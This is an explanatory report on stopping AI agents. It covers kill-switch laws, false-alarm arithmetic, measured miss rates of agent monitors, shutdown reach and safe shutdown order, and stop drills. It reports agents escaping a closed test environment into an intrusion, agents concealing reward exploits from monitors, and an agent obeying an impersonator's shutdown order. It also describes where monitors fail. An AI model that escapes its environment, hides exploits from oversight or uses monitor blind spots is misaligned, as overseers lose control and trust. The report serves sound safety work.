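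The legal shares depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar material that spreads through online platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove it. Someone who stressed that platforms can't reliably screen such material beforehand would count many of these cases as technical gaps. He also has no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

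People stopped 38 of 120 incidents involving autonomous systems, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for systems with no autonomy. In 35 of the 82 incidents that nobody stopped, something needed for a stop was missing, usually the technical means. Perez concentrates on those 35, but his counts imply that in the other 47, or 57 percent of the 82, a stop was available and nobody used it. The corresponding share for systems with no autonomy is 26 percent.

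So in this sample, people failed to order an autonomous system stopped more often than they lacked the means to stop it. But an "available" stop can be a regulator's legal power as well as a button, so not all of these 47 cases involve someone who ignored an alert. The sample also contains few software agents like OpenAI's. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents.

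The coding is uncertain. In about 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Their judgments about autonomy were among the least reliable. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed his coding of five, so two models can agree on the wrong answer.

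The database also misses most quiet, early stops. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and deepfakes attract more reports than an agent that misfiles records. An owner therefore can't use the 80 percent with no stop to estimate how likely her own staff are to stop an agent, but the data are a reason to check whether they would use the switch they have.

### Who could order a company to stop

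Governments could decide to stop a system instead of leaving the decision to a company, but few have given themselves a clear power to do so. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven apply to a system that is already running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The EU Act leaves control of its stop button to private companies, and no American AI law gives officials the power to halt a running system.

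The American government has already forced a stop without such a law. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and already known. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a program to block the method. Anthropic was able to shut off the models, though the two sides disputed the authority and evidence for the order.

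Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It covers a company if its system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such a company would have to be able to do the following:

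- stop a model from processing new requests
- cut off users or block suspicious accounts
- reduce the model's computing power or disable individual abilities
- shut the model down completely

Officials would have to send an order to the company, since they would have no switch of their own. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", confirm that it had done so, and keep the model and its records for investigators. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting access and order a shutdown only if that failed.

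The table compares this bill with another American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and with the Korean and Vietnamese laws.

| Law or bill | Who may order a stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A listed loss of control, such as sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
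| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | The commerce secretary | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agencies, while developers and providers must also act themselves | A serious incident |

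The AI Kill Switch Act answers more of Perez's questions than most laws do, because it names an official and lists the evidence. It would still be slow, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident and the secretary would then have to consult two other officials before giving an order. Even if those 15 days had begun with the first intrusion at Hugging Face on 11 July, the report would have been due on 26 July, nearly two weeks after the break-in ended. Officials could act sooner if they learned of an incident sooner, but the bill would do more to stop a model that stays dangerous for weeks than an agent that does its damage within hours.

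The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered the OpenAI incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test, mostly with an unreleased model. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the bill's posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

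A company that defied an emergency order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). For a system that earns $500 million a year, each day of defiance could cost about 15 days of revenue. For one that earns $20 billion a year, it could cost just over a third of a day's revenue, so the largest companies would lose less, relative to their revenue, by delaying.

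The FRONTIER Act is mainly about audits, safety plans and incident reports. It also includes a power to suspend or restrict a company's development of AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 9 September, two other House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September, but senators expected none of the AI bills to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

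By late November, neither House bill that would create a power to order a stop had become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and that their party will control both chambers in the new Congress.

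## Whether automatic triggers fire when they should

An automatic trigger works without a decision from an official or an on-call engineer, but it can halt a harmless agent or let a harmful one continue. A more sensitive trigger usually misses fewer harmful agents but halts more harmless ones.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

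| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All actions | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The detector judges 99.9 percent of all actions correctly, yet fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. People who expect most alarms to be real overlook how rare harmful actions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The University of Texas at Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives a milder example. If 1 percent of network traffic is an attack and a detector correctly identifies 90 percent of attacks and 90 percent of ordinary traffic, about 92 percent of its alarms are false.

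Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit such detectors more than anything else. In the example, if the detector caught all 10 harmful actions, 10 of its 1,010 alarms would be real, which is hardly an improvement. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless actions, 9 of 109 alarms would be real, or about 8 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless action in about 111,000.

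### When a doubtful alarm justifies a stop

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Stopping the agent is better when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C ÷ (C + H), the same rule that applies to on-call staff. C is the loss from a false stop, as before, and H is the harm that a correct stop prevents. H may be less than the total harm, since the agent may have done some damage before the trigger fires.

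With C = $1,000 and H = $1 million, the bar is 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.1 percent. About 0.9 percent of the alarms in the example are real, which is nine times the bar. If the company stops an agent on every alarm, it loses about $1 million a day to 1,000 false stops and averts $9 million of harm. The net gain is about $8 million a day, even though 99 percent of the stops are unnecessary. If each correct stop averted less than about $111,000 of harm, the false stops would cost more than the correct ones saved.

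The 0.9 percent is an average, and some alarms are more likely to be real than others. Suppose 100 of the alarms are strong and include 8 of the real ones, while the other 909 include only one. The weak alarms are then real about 0.11 percent of the time, barely above the threshold for acting on them. Acting on them contributes only about $92,000 of the company's $8 million gain. If C were $1,200, the company should ignore them.

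Given these numbers, an automatic stop is better than one that waits for a person. At five minutes each, 1,009 alarms would take 84 hours to review, a full day's work for more than ten people. Each reviewer would see less than one real alarm a day on average and would probably learn to expect none. The agents would keep running while alarms waited for review, and H would shrink with every minute of delay. A program can halt an agent before anyone reviews the alarm, and it applies the same test to the thousandth alarm as to the first. The company still has to pay someone to check the halted agents, and that expense belongs in C.

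Acting on every signal is costly, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. The company should pause a fast agent during the wait, just as on-call staff should pause one while they investigate.

### What published tests have found

The example's 90 percent is close to what AI companies report for programs that check their coding agents' actions, but its invented false-alarm rate is lower than the one Anthropic measured. Anthropic's program first runs a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower review that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The company tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

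| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% |

The review removes 810 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions but misses about 10 more of every 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, this is a good trade unless missing a dangerous action does more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false block. The miss rate was measured on only 52 dangerous cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

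OpenAI has a similar program for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the snapshot, because it doesn't include the number of dangerous actions among the 713 approved.

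Results depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side. Anthropic's program missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81 percent) and blocked 20 percent of the harmless ones. Few everyday tasks are likely to be this ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict the 17 percent, but a company whose users give vague instructions should expect more misses. Developers can improve a monitor once somebody finds its weaknesses. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British safety company, test the program with simulated attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the program, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

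In everyday use, missed stops are hard to count because they raise no alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that partly addresses this problem. The first layer looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity and accepts many false alarms. Later layers examine the flagged cases more closely, and the most thorough one compares the agent's records with network logs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag. If that sample contained 3 harmful cases, the first layer would probably have missed about 60 in all. The estimate would leave out any harmful cases that the later layers also failed to recognize.

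OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment. A live case in September is better evidence, because the engineers hadn't studied it beforehand. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system can now pause the work automatically for some critical alerts.

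### Two votes out of three

Another way to reduce errors is to use several detectors and let them vote. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and the agent halts when at least two of them flag an action. The vote misses a harmful action if exactly two detectors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

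3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

It flags a harmless action with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent.

| Rule for stopping | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms in a million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% | 29,700 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 298 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |

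Requiring two of the three detectors to agree reduces both kinds of error, while the other voting rules each reduce one kind and increase the other. But the calculation assumes that the detectors err independently, and voting would not help if all three made the same mistakes.

Even a partial overlap in the detectors' errors makes voting much less reliable. Suppose the error rates stay the same, but all three detectors share half of their mistakes. Two-of-three voting then misses 5.8 percent of harmful actions instead of 2.8 percent. False alarms increase far more, from 298 per million actions to about 5,100.

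Monitors built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Developers train these models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so the same unusual wording may mislead all of them. The monitors may also share instructions and read the same records. If a log omits a customer's request for a deletion, three monitors reading that log will all lack that information.

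Running the same monitor repeatedly adds much less protection than it would if its misses were independent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. These counts put the average detection rate in a single run between 23 and 47 percent. If the misses had been independent, even the lower rate would have left only about three attacks undetected in all ten runs, instead of 20.

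A person and a program may also miss the same commands. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the program missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the program's. Adding the testers' refusals to the program's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

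Using different kinds of evidence probably helps more than adding copies of one model. A company could combine a model that reads the agent's actions, a simple count of deleted records and a check of network traffic. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its monitor so that a plausible but mistaken explanation can't mislead both the agent and the monitor.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

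Detectors for agents mostly look for rare events, but people may also change their behaviour because they know a trigger exists. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5 percent move from the previous close in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day.

The index hit both limits that Monday and again on Thursday. The Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016) reported that on Thursday, selling intensified after the 15-minute pause and the index quickly fell the remaining 2 percentage points. That evening the authorities suspended the rule, the shortest-lived in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

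The rule gave traders a reason to hurry. When the index was down 4 percent, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a 5 percent fall would halt trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall would halt it until the next day. It was safer to sell at once, but each sale pushed the index closer to the limit, which economists call a magnet effect. After the pause, the index was only 2 percentage points from the second limit, so traders had even more reason to sell immediately. Analysts and investors quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) complained that the two limits were too low and too close together.

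The regulator said the breaker had done more harm than good but hadn't been the main cause of the slump. It also said the breaker had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland institute. Traders had another reason to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was due to end on Friday, and some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Researchers still disagree about whether a magnet effect operated, so the case is better evidence that a trigger can fail to calm people than that the breaker caused the crash.

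The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave traders much less to fear, because they could soon sell again. A shared budget can create the Chinese problem for owners of agents. If forty teams know that all their agents will halt once their combined spending reaches $10,000, each team has a reason to start its jobs early, and the money runs out sooner. Giving each team a separate budget would remove that reason.

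Training can also teach models to avoid setting off a trigger. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in how it scored them without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When a monitor flags a model during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged so that the model gains nothing by hiding what it did.

### Users who switch the trigger off

Acting on doubtful alarms prevents harm only if the trigger stays on, and users who lose an afternoon's work to false stops may disable it. Suppose a sensitive trigger catches 90 percent of harmful actions and a less sensitive one catches 80 percent. If more than about 11 percent of users disable the sensitive trigger and nobody disables the other, the less sensitive one stops more harm overall, assuming that all users do equally risky work.

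Something similar already happens with approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that these requests lead some Codex users to turn off the sandbox and others to write very broad exceptions to it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. These users were avoiding questions rather than automatic stops, but a false stop can interrupt work just as much.

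One response is to pause agents instead of ending their work. If a person can restart a paused agent in a minute, C might fall from $1,000 to $10. The 1,000 daily false stops would then waste $10,000 instead of $1 million, and users would have less reason to resent them. But the product has to support resuming, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, says that there is no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, which makes C larger. The monitor also works after the fact, so a harmful action may already be complete, which makes H smaller.

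Another way to handle false blocks is to make the stop narrower. The programs for Claude Code and Codex usually block one action and let the agent look for another way to do the job. Of the 7 actions denied in OpenAI's snapshot, 4 led to a safer alternative and 3 to a question for the user. A narrower stop matters most in long jobs. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a harmless job of 500 checked actions has about an 87 percent chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). Few long jobs would finish if each block ended the job, but most users may never notice a block if the agent just tries a different command.

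But a narrow stop leaves the agent running, so a harmful agent can do something else. OpenAI therefore has Codex abandon its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who thinks a denial was wrong can approve that exact action for one retry, which is much safer than turning the reviewer off. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a kill switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

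ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, reports that the security company Check Point wants agents stopped automatically and immediately when an outsider has taken control of them, but offered a safer alternative when they have merely gone too far in pursuing their task. In the company's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any safeguard. Check Point hasn't tested this in a commercial product, and the trigger would have to distinguish the two dangers. When it can't, pausing the agent is the safer choice as long as somebody can easily resume it.

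## Whether the stop reaches everything and leaves things safe

Halting the right agent in time may not end the trouble, because agents hand work to other programs. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent doesn't cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment has gone through or can still be stopped.

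### What keeps going after an agent halts

Killing an agent's process, the running program on one computer, can leave several things active:

- helper agents it has started, which may run on other machines
- jobs it has put in a queue or scheduled for later
- payments, orders and other instructions that another system has already accepted
- passwords and access tokens, which still work for any program that has a copy
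- copies of the same agent or model that other people run

An agent hasn't fully stopped until every part of its work has ended. Suppose the agent in the first invented example halts after 110 seconds and 330 deletions, but has already started three helpers on another server, each deleting one item a second. If nobody finds the helpers for an hour, they delete another 10,800 items. Gulf News warns that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

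Helpers can also start helpers. If each agent may start five, a single agent can lead to five others with one level of helpers, or 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 with three. Anthropic's service for running agents limits both the number of levels and the number of agents working at once, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues.

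Some of the software around an agent exists to keep it running. Many servers have a supervisor program that restarts any process that dies, which is useful after a crash but also restarts an agent that someone is trying to stop. A coordinating agent may likewise reassign a helper's work to a new helper when the first stops responding. Whoever stops the agent has to disable these mechanisms too.

The same leftovers build up when a company retires an agent. Bengio and colleagues don't cover retirement in their guidance on agents, but they say future work should study how to revoke credentials, end helpers and background tasks, and keep the records an investigator might need. An Australian Government technical standard requires government agencies to shut down or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to an AI system, and an addendum extends this to each individual agent.

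### Six places to act

People can stop an agent at six places. The speeds in the table are rough and depend on the set-up.

| Where the stop acts | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | About a second for someone at the machine | One program on one machine | Work breaks off wherever it happens to be |
| Harness | Up to the length of the current action | The session, and any helpers the harness keeps track of | Few, if the harness can finish or undo the current step |
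| Credentials | Seconds to hours | Every program that uses them, on any machine, but only at the services concerned | Nobody can use them to tidy up afterwards |
| Network | Seconds | All outside services at once, but no local work | Other programs and remote staff may lose their connection |
| Model service | Seconds, once the provider acts | Every agent that uses the blocked account or model | Harmless agents halt too |
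| Hardware | At once | Everything on that server and nothing elsewhere | Unsaved work and evidence in the server's memory disappear |

No single row covers everything in the list of leftovers, and different companies may control different rows. Perez points out that the developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it.

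Revoking an agent's credentials often doesn't end its access immediately. Many services issue an access token that is valid for a fixed time, such as an hour, and accept it without checking with the issuer again. Cancelling the login prevents the agent from getting a new token, but the old one keeps working until it expires. A one-hour token can therefore add up to an hour to the time it takes to stop the agent.

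More credentials also take longer to replace. SANS, which trains security staff, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential and when they last actually did so. If 40 agents had five credentials each, one person taking two minutes per credential would need six hours and 40 minutes to replace all 200.

Unplugging a server is quick, but Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug. Perez cites proposals to build off-switches into chips, which could reach many machines if the machines' owners had already installed such chips.

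A stop at the model service reaches the most agents. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, every agent that relied on them lost access, whatever it was doing. But a harness that switches to another provider when the first one fails would have kept running.

### Cutting the network and the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on 20 August 2026 that combines several of these places. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice responds to incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised, and that the agency is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

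The NCSC wants organizations to always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough. Organizations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent's communication with the systems that run its models.

Cutting the link to the model has an advantage over the other stops because it halts every agent that shares the link, including helper agents nobody knew about, once they finish their current commands. It is also easy to reverse if the stop was a mistake. But it requires a link that people can cut. Organizations have one if they follow the NCSC's advice to run agents and models on separate machines where possible.

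A very secure set-up can make it harder to find the connection to cut. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels. At the lowest, an agent has unrestricted access, and at the highest, it has no outside connection and uses a model on the organization's own machines. Cutting off internet access would not stop an agent at the highest level, because it has none, so its owner needs a switch on the internal connection between the harness and the model.

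The agency's advice on credentials would also speed up a stop. It suggests giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and using a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the password to each request so that the agent never holds it. Shutting down the proxy cuts off everything that went through it, without anyone having to replace 200 passwords one at a time.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to trace an agent's traffic to its owner. Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the July intrusion, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to halt the agents. With a name and a working contact, a victim can ask the owner to stop the agent.

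### Pause, redirect, stop and reverse

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus includes a principle of interruptibility. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls. Bengio and colleagues want developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as system-level privileges. They cite a Singapore government case study of OpenClaw that recommends the same for kill switches. Yue's messages had no such privilege, since OpenClaw passed them to the model.

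Under this principle, a range of responses is better than a single button. IBM's "containment ladder" starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a quarantine that suspends one faulty queue of transactions while the rest of the agent keeps working. Someone who suspects a fault only in an agent's refunds could suspend those and let it keep answering customers. A narrow stop is safe only if that person has correctly identified the faulty part.

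Most off-switches don't reverse what an agent has already done. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. If opening an account takes twelve steps, one command would undo all twelve, and nobody would have to work out which ones the agent had completed. But an undo stack can't recall a welcome e-mail that has already been sent, so the company could only send a correction.

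Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reverting an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in. That is reasonable for files and databases, but it works less well for a payment to another company, whose bank has no duty to respond to a command from the sender's harness. The report's practices also come largely from companies' own documents, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind them varies considerably.

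### Why stopping can do harm

Stopping a chemical plant the wrong way can cause the accident the stop is meant to prevent, because the plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without considering the plant's state can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Automatic systems do the same when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and in a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. When an American court halts a workplace because of imminent danger, the law lets the owner shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

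The standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The gentler stop can also be faster. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time after a category 0 stop, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it before cutting the power. Perez cites a 1989 report that Washington's escalators also had two kinds of stop. An ordinary stop slowed them to a halt within 60 inches, so that riders kept their balance, while the emergency button stopped them at once.

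Killing an agent's process is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the harness would accept no new commands, finish or undo the current step, revoke the credentials and then end the process. A pause that leaves the process loaded and the credentials valid resembles category 2. Machine builders are not allowed to use category 2 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. A paused agent with valid credentials can likewise start acting again if someone clicks "resume" too soon.

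Someone can also misuse a stop. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. It did, and it also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The harness should therefore check who is giving the order and keep the files, which investigators and whoever restarts the agent will need.

### An interrupted migration

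The order of an agent's steps can determine whether an abrupt stop is safe. For example, an agent might move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one in batches of 500. It reads each batch into memory, deletes it from the old database, and then writes it to the new one. If someone kills the process between the deletion and the write, those 500 records are lost, because the only copy was in the process's memory.

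If the agent writes and checks each batch before deleting the original, the same stop loses no records and leaves at most 500 in both databases. The duplicates still need cleaning up, because a program that uses both databases might bill those customers twice.

With the dangerous order, the operator faces a choice. Suppose the agent would need 40 seconds to finish the batch, and that because of some other fault it damages r records a second while it runs. An abrupt stop loses 500 records, and an orderly one loses 40r. The orderly stop is better if

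40r < 500, which means r < 12.5 records a second.

The orderly stop loses 120 records at 3 records a second and 4,000 at 100 a second. People shouldn't have to calculate these losses in an emergency, and the safer order of steps removes the need, because an abrupt stop then loses nothing.

Databases offer some protection because a program can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the connection breaks before the transaction is complete, the database undoes the changes automatically. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database and can't include an e-mail or a bank payment.

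Once a full stop has revoked the agent's credentials, the harness can't use them to restore a batch that was only partly moved. But leaving the credentials valid gives a faulty agent more time to do damage. One solution is to have a separate, ordinary program do the cleanup without involving the model. This program has its own narrow permissions and can finish or undo only the steps recorded in the log.

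Restarting an agent too early can repeat the harm. If the process stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the restarted agent may pay again. The payment service can prevent this by requiring a unique number on each payment and ignoring repeats. Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for scheduled work before they restart an agent. They may also have to check its memory, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions can restart with the same mistaken note. Bengio and colleagues suggest saving copies of the memory at intervals so that staff can restore an earlier one.

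Some damage remains however carefully people stop the agent. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. A country that relies on such an agent needs a reserve of water as well as an off-switch.

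### A switch that nobody has tested

An off-switch is rarely used, so a fault in it may go unnoticed until an emergency. At Knight Capital, nobody discovered for seven years that the old trading function could no longer stop itself.

Regular tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. Let λ be the average number of hidden faults a year and T the time between tests in years. Suppose every test finds any fault and staff repair it at once. A time t after a test, the chance that the switch is broken is about λt. It rises steadily from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is half the maximum:

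average chance of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2.

With one fault in five years, λ is 0.2.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the switch fails |
|---|---|
| One year | 10% |
| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

The formula is an approximation for small λT. The exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4 percent. If nobody tests the switch, the chance that it is broken after five years is about 63 percent (1 − e⁻¹).

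These assumptions fit software less well than they fit valves. Valves wear out, but software usually breaks because someone has changed it or something it depends on. Testing the off-switch after every update may therefore be more useful than testing it monthly. An update that makes an agent misbehave could also break its off-switch, in which case the switch is most likely to fail when someone needs it.

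Most tests also miss some faults. OpenClaw's "/stop" once failed only while a long compression command was running, so a test on an idle agent would have succeeded. Suppose a quick monthly test can find 90 percent of faults and only a full yearly test finds the rest. The average chance of failure is then

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.8 percent.

More than half of this comes from the tenth of the faults that the monthly test can't find.

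The formula also doesn't cover sabotage. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. Someone who tampers with a safety system has a strong incentive to let it keep passing its routine tests.

### A stand-down drill for forty agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a test called a stand-down drill. After an order to stop, testers check that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. Until an organization is sure its agents will stop, it should give them no access to its systems.

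The drill has to include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately communicated with each other. Stopping a whole team is also less reliable than stopping one agent. If each of forty agents independently halts 98 percent of the time, all forty halt only 45 percent of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

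A company with forty agents could run the drill in five stages.

1. *Preparation.* Staff give the agents harmless work in a copy of the real system. The work includes starting helpers, scheduling a job for the next morning and sending a payment to a test account.
2. *The order.* Whoever is on call gives it without advance notice to the team, using the same tools as in an emergency. The engineers who built the switch only watch.
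3. *Timing.* Observers measure the time from the order to the last action by any agent or helper, to the moment when the last credential stops working, and to the moment when staff have a complete list of unfinished work.
4. *Waiting.* The next day, staff check that the scheduled job hasn't run and that nothing has restarted.
5. *Recovery.* Staff repair or undo the unfinished work, and a second person approves the restart.

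The measurements should come from the database, the payment service and the network, because an agent's own message that it has stopped is weak evidence. The shutdown passes only if all forty agents and every helper have stopped within the time to harm, no credential still works, staff can account for every record and payment, and the logs are intact.

Some owners won't be able to stop their agents in time. If forty agents each delete 3 records a second, they delete 500 in about four seconds, before anyone could plausibly order them to stop, so only a limit set in advance can protect the owner.

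A good record should not make anyone too confident, because even after twelve monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. A drill on a copy of the system may also miss a forgotten account that exists only in the real one, so the company should sometimes run a drill on the live agents at a quiet hour.

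Night drills matter too. The NCSC suggests organizations may want to run agents during office hours at first, then add nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective. A company could require a successful 3 a.m. drill before letting agents work overnight.

### What developers disclose

Customers can seldom tell from public documents whether an agent would pass such a drill. The 2025 AI Agent Index looked for public information on eight safety-related points for each of thirty deployed agents, 240 points in total. According to Perez, it found nothing on 135 of them (56 percent). The developers of 25 of the agents had published no results of internal safety tests, and most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

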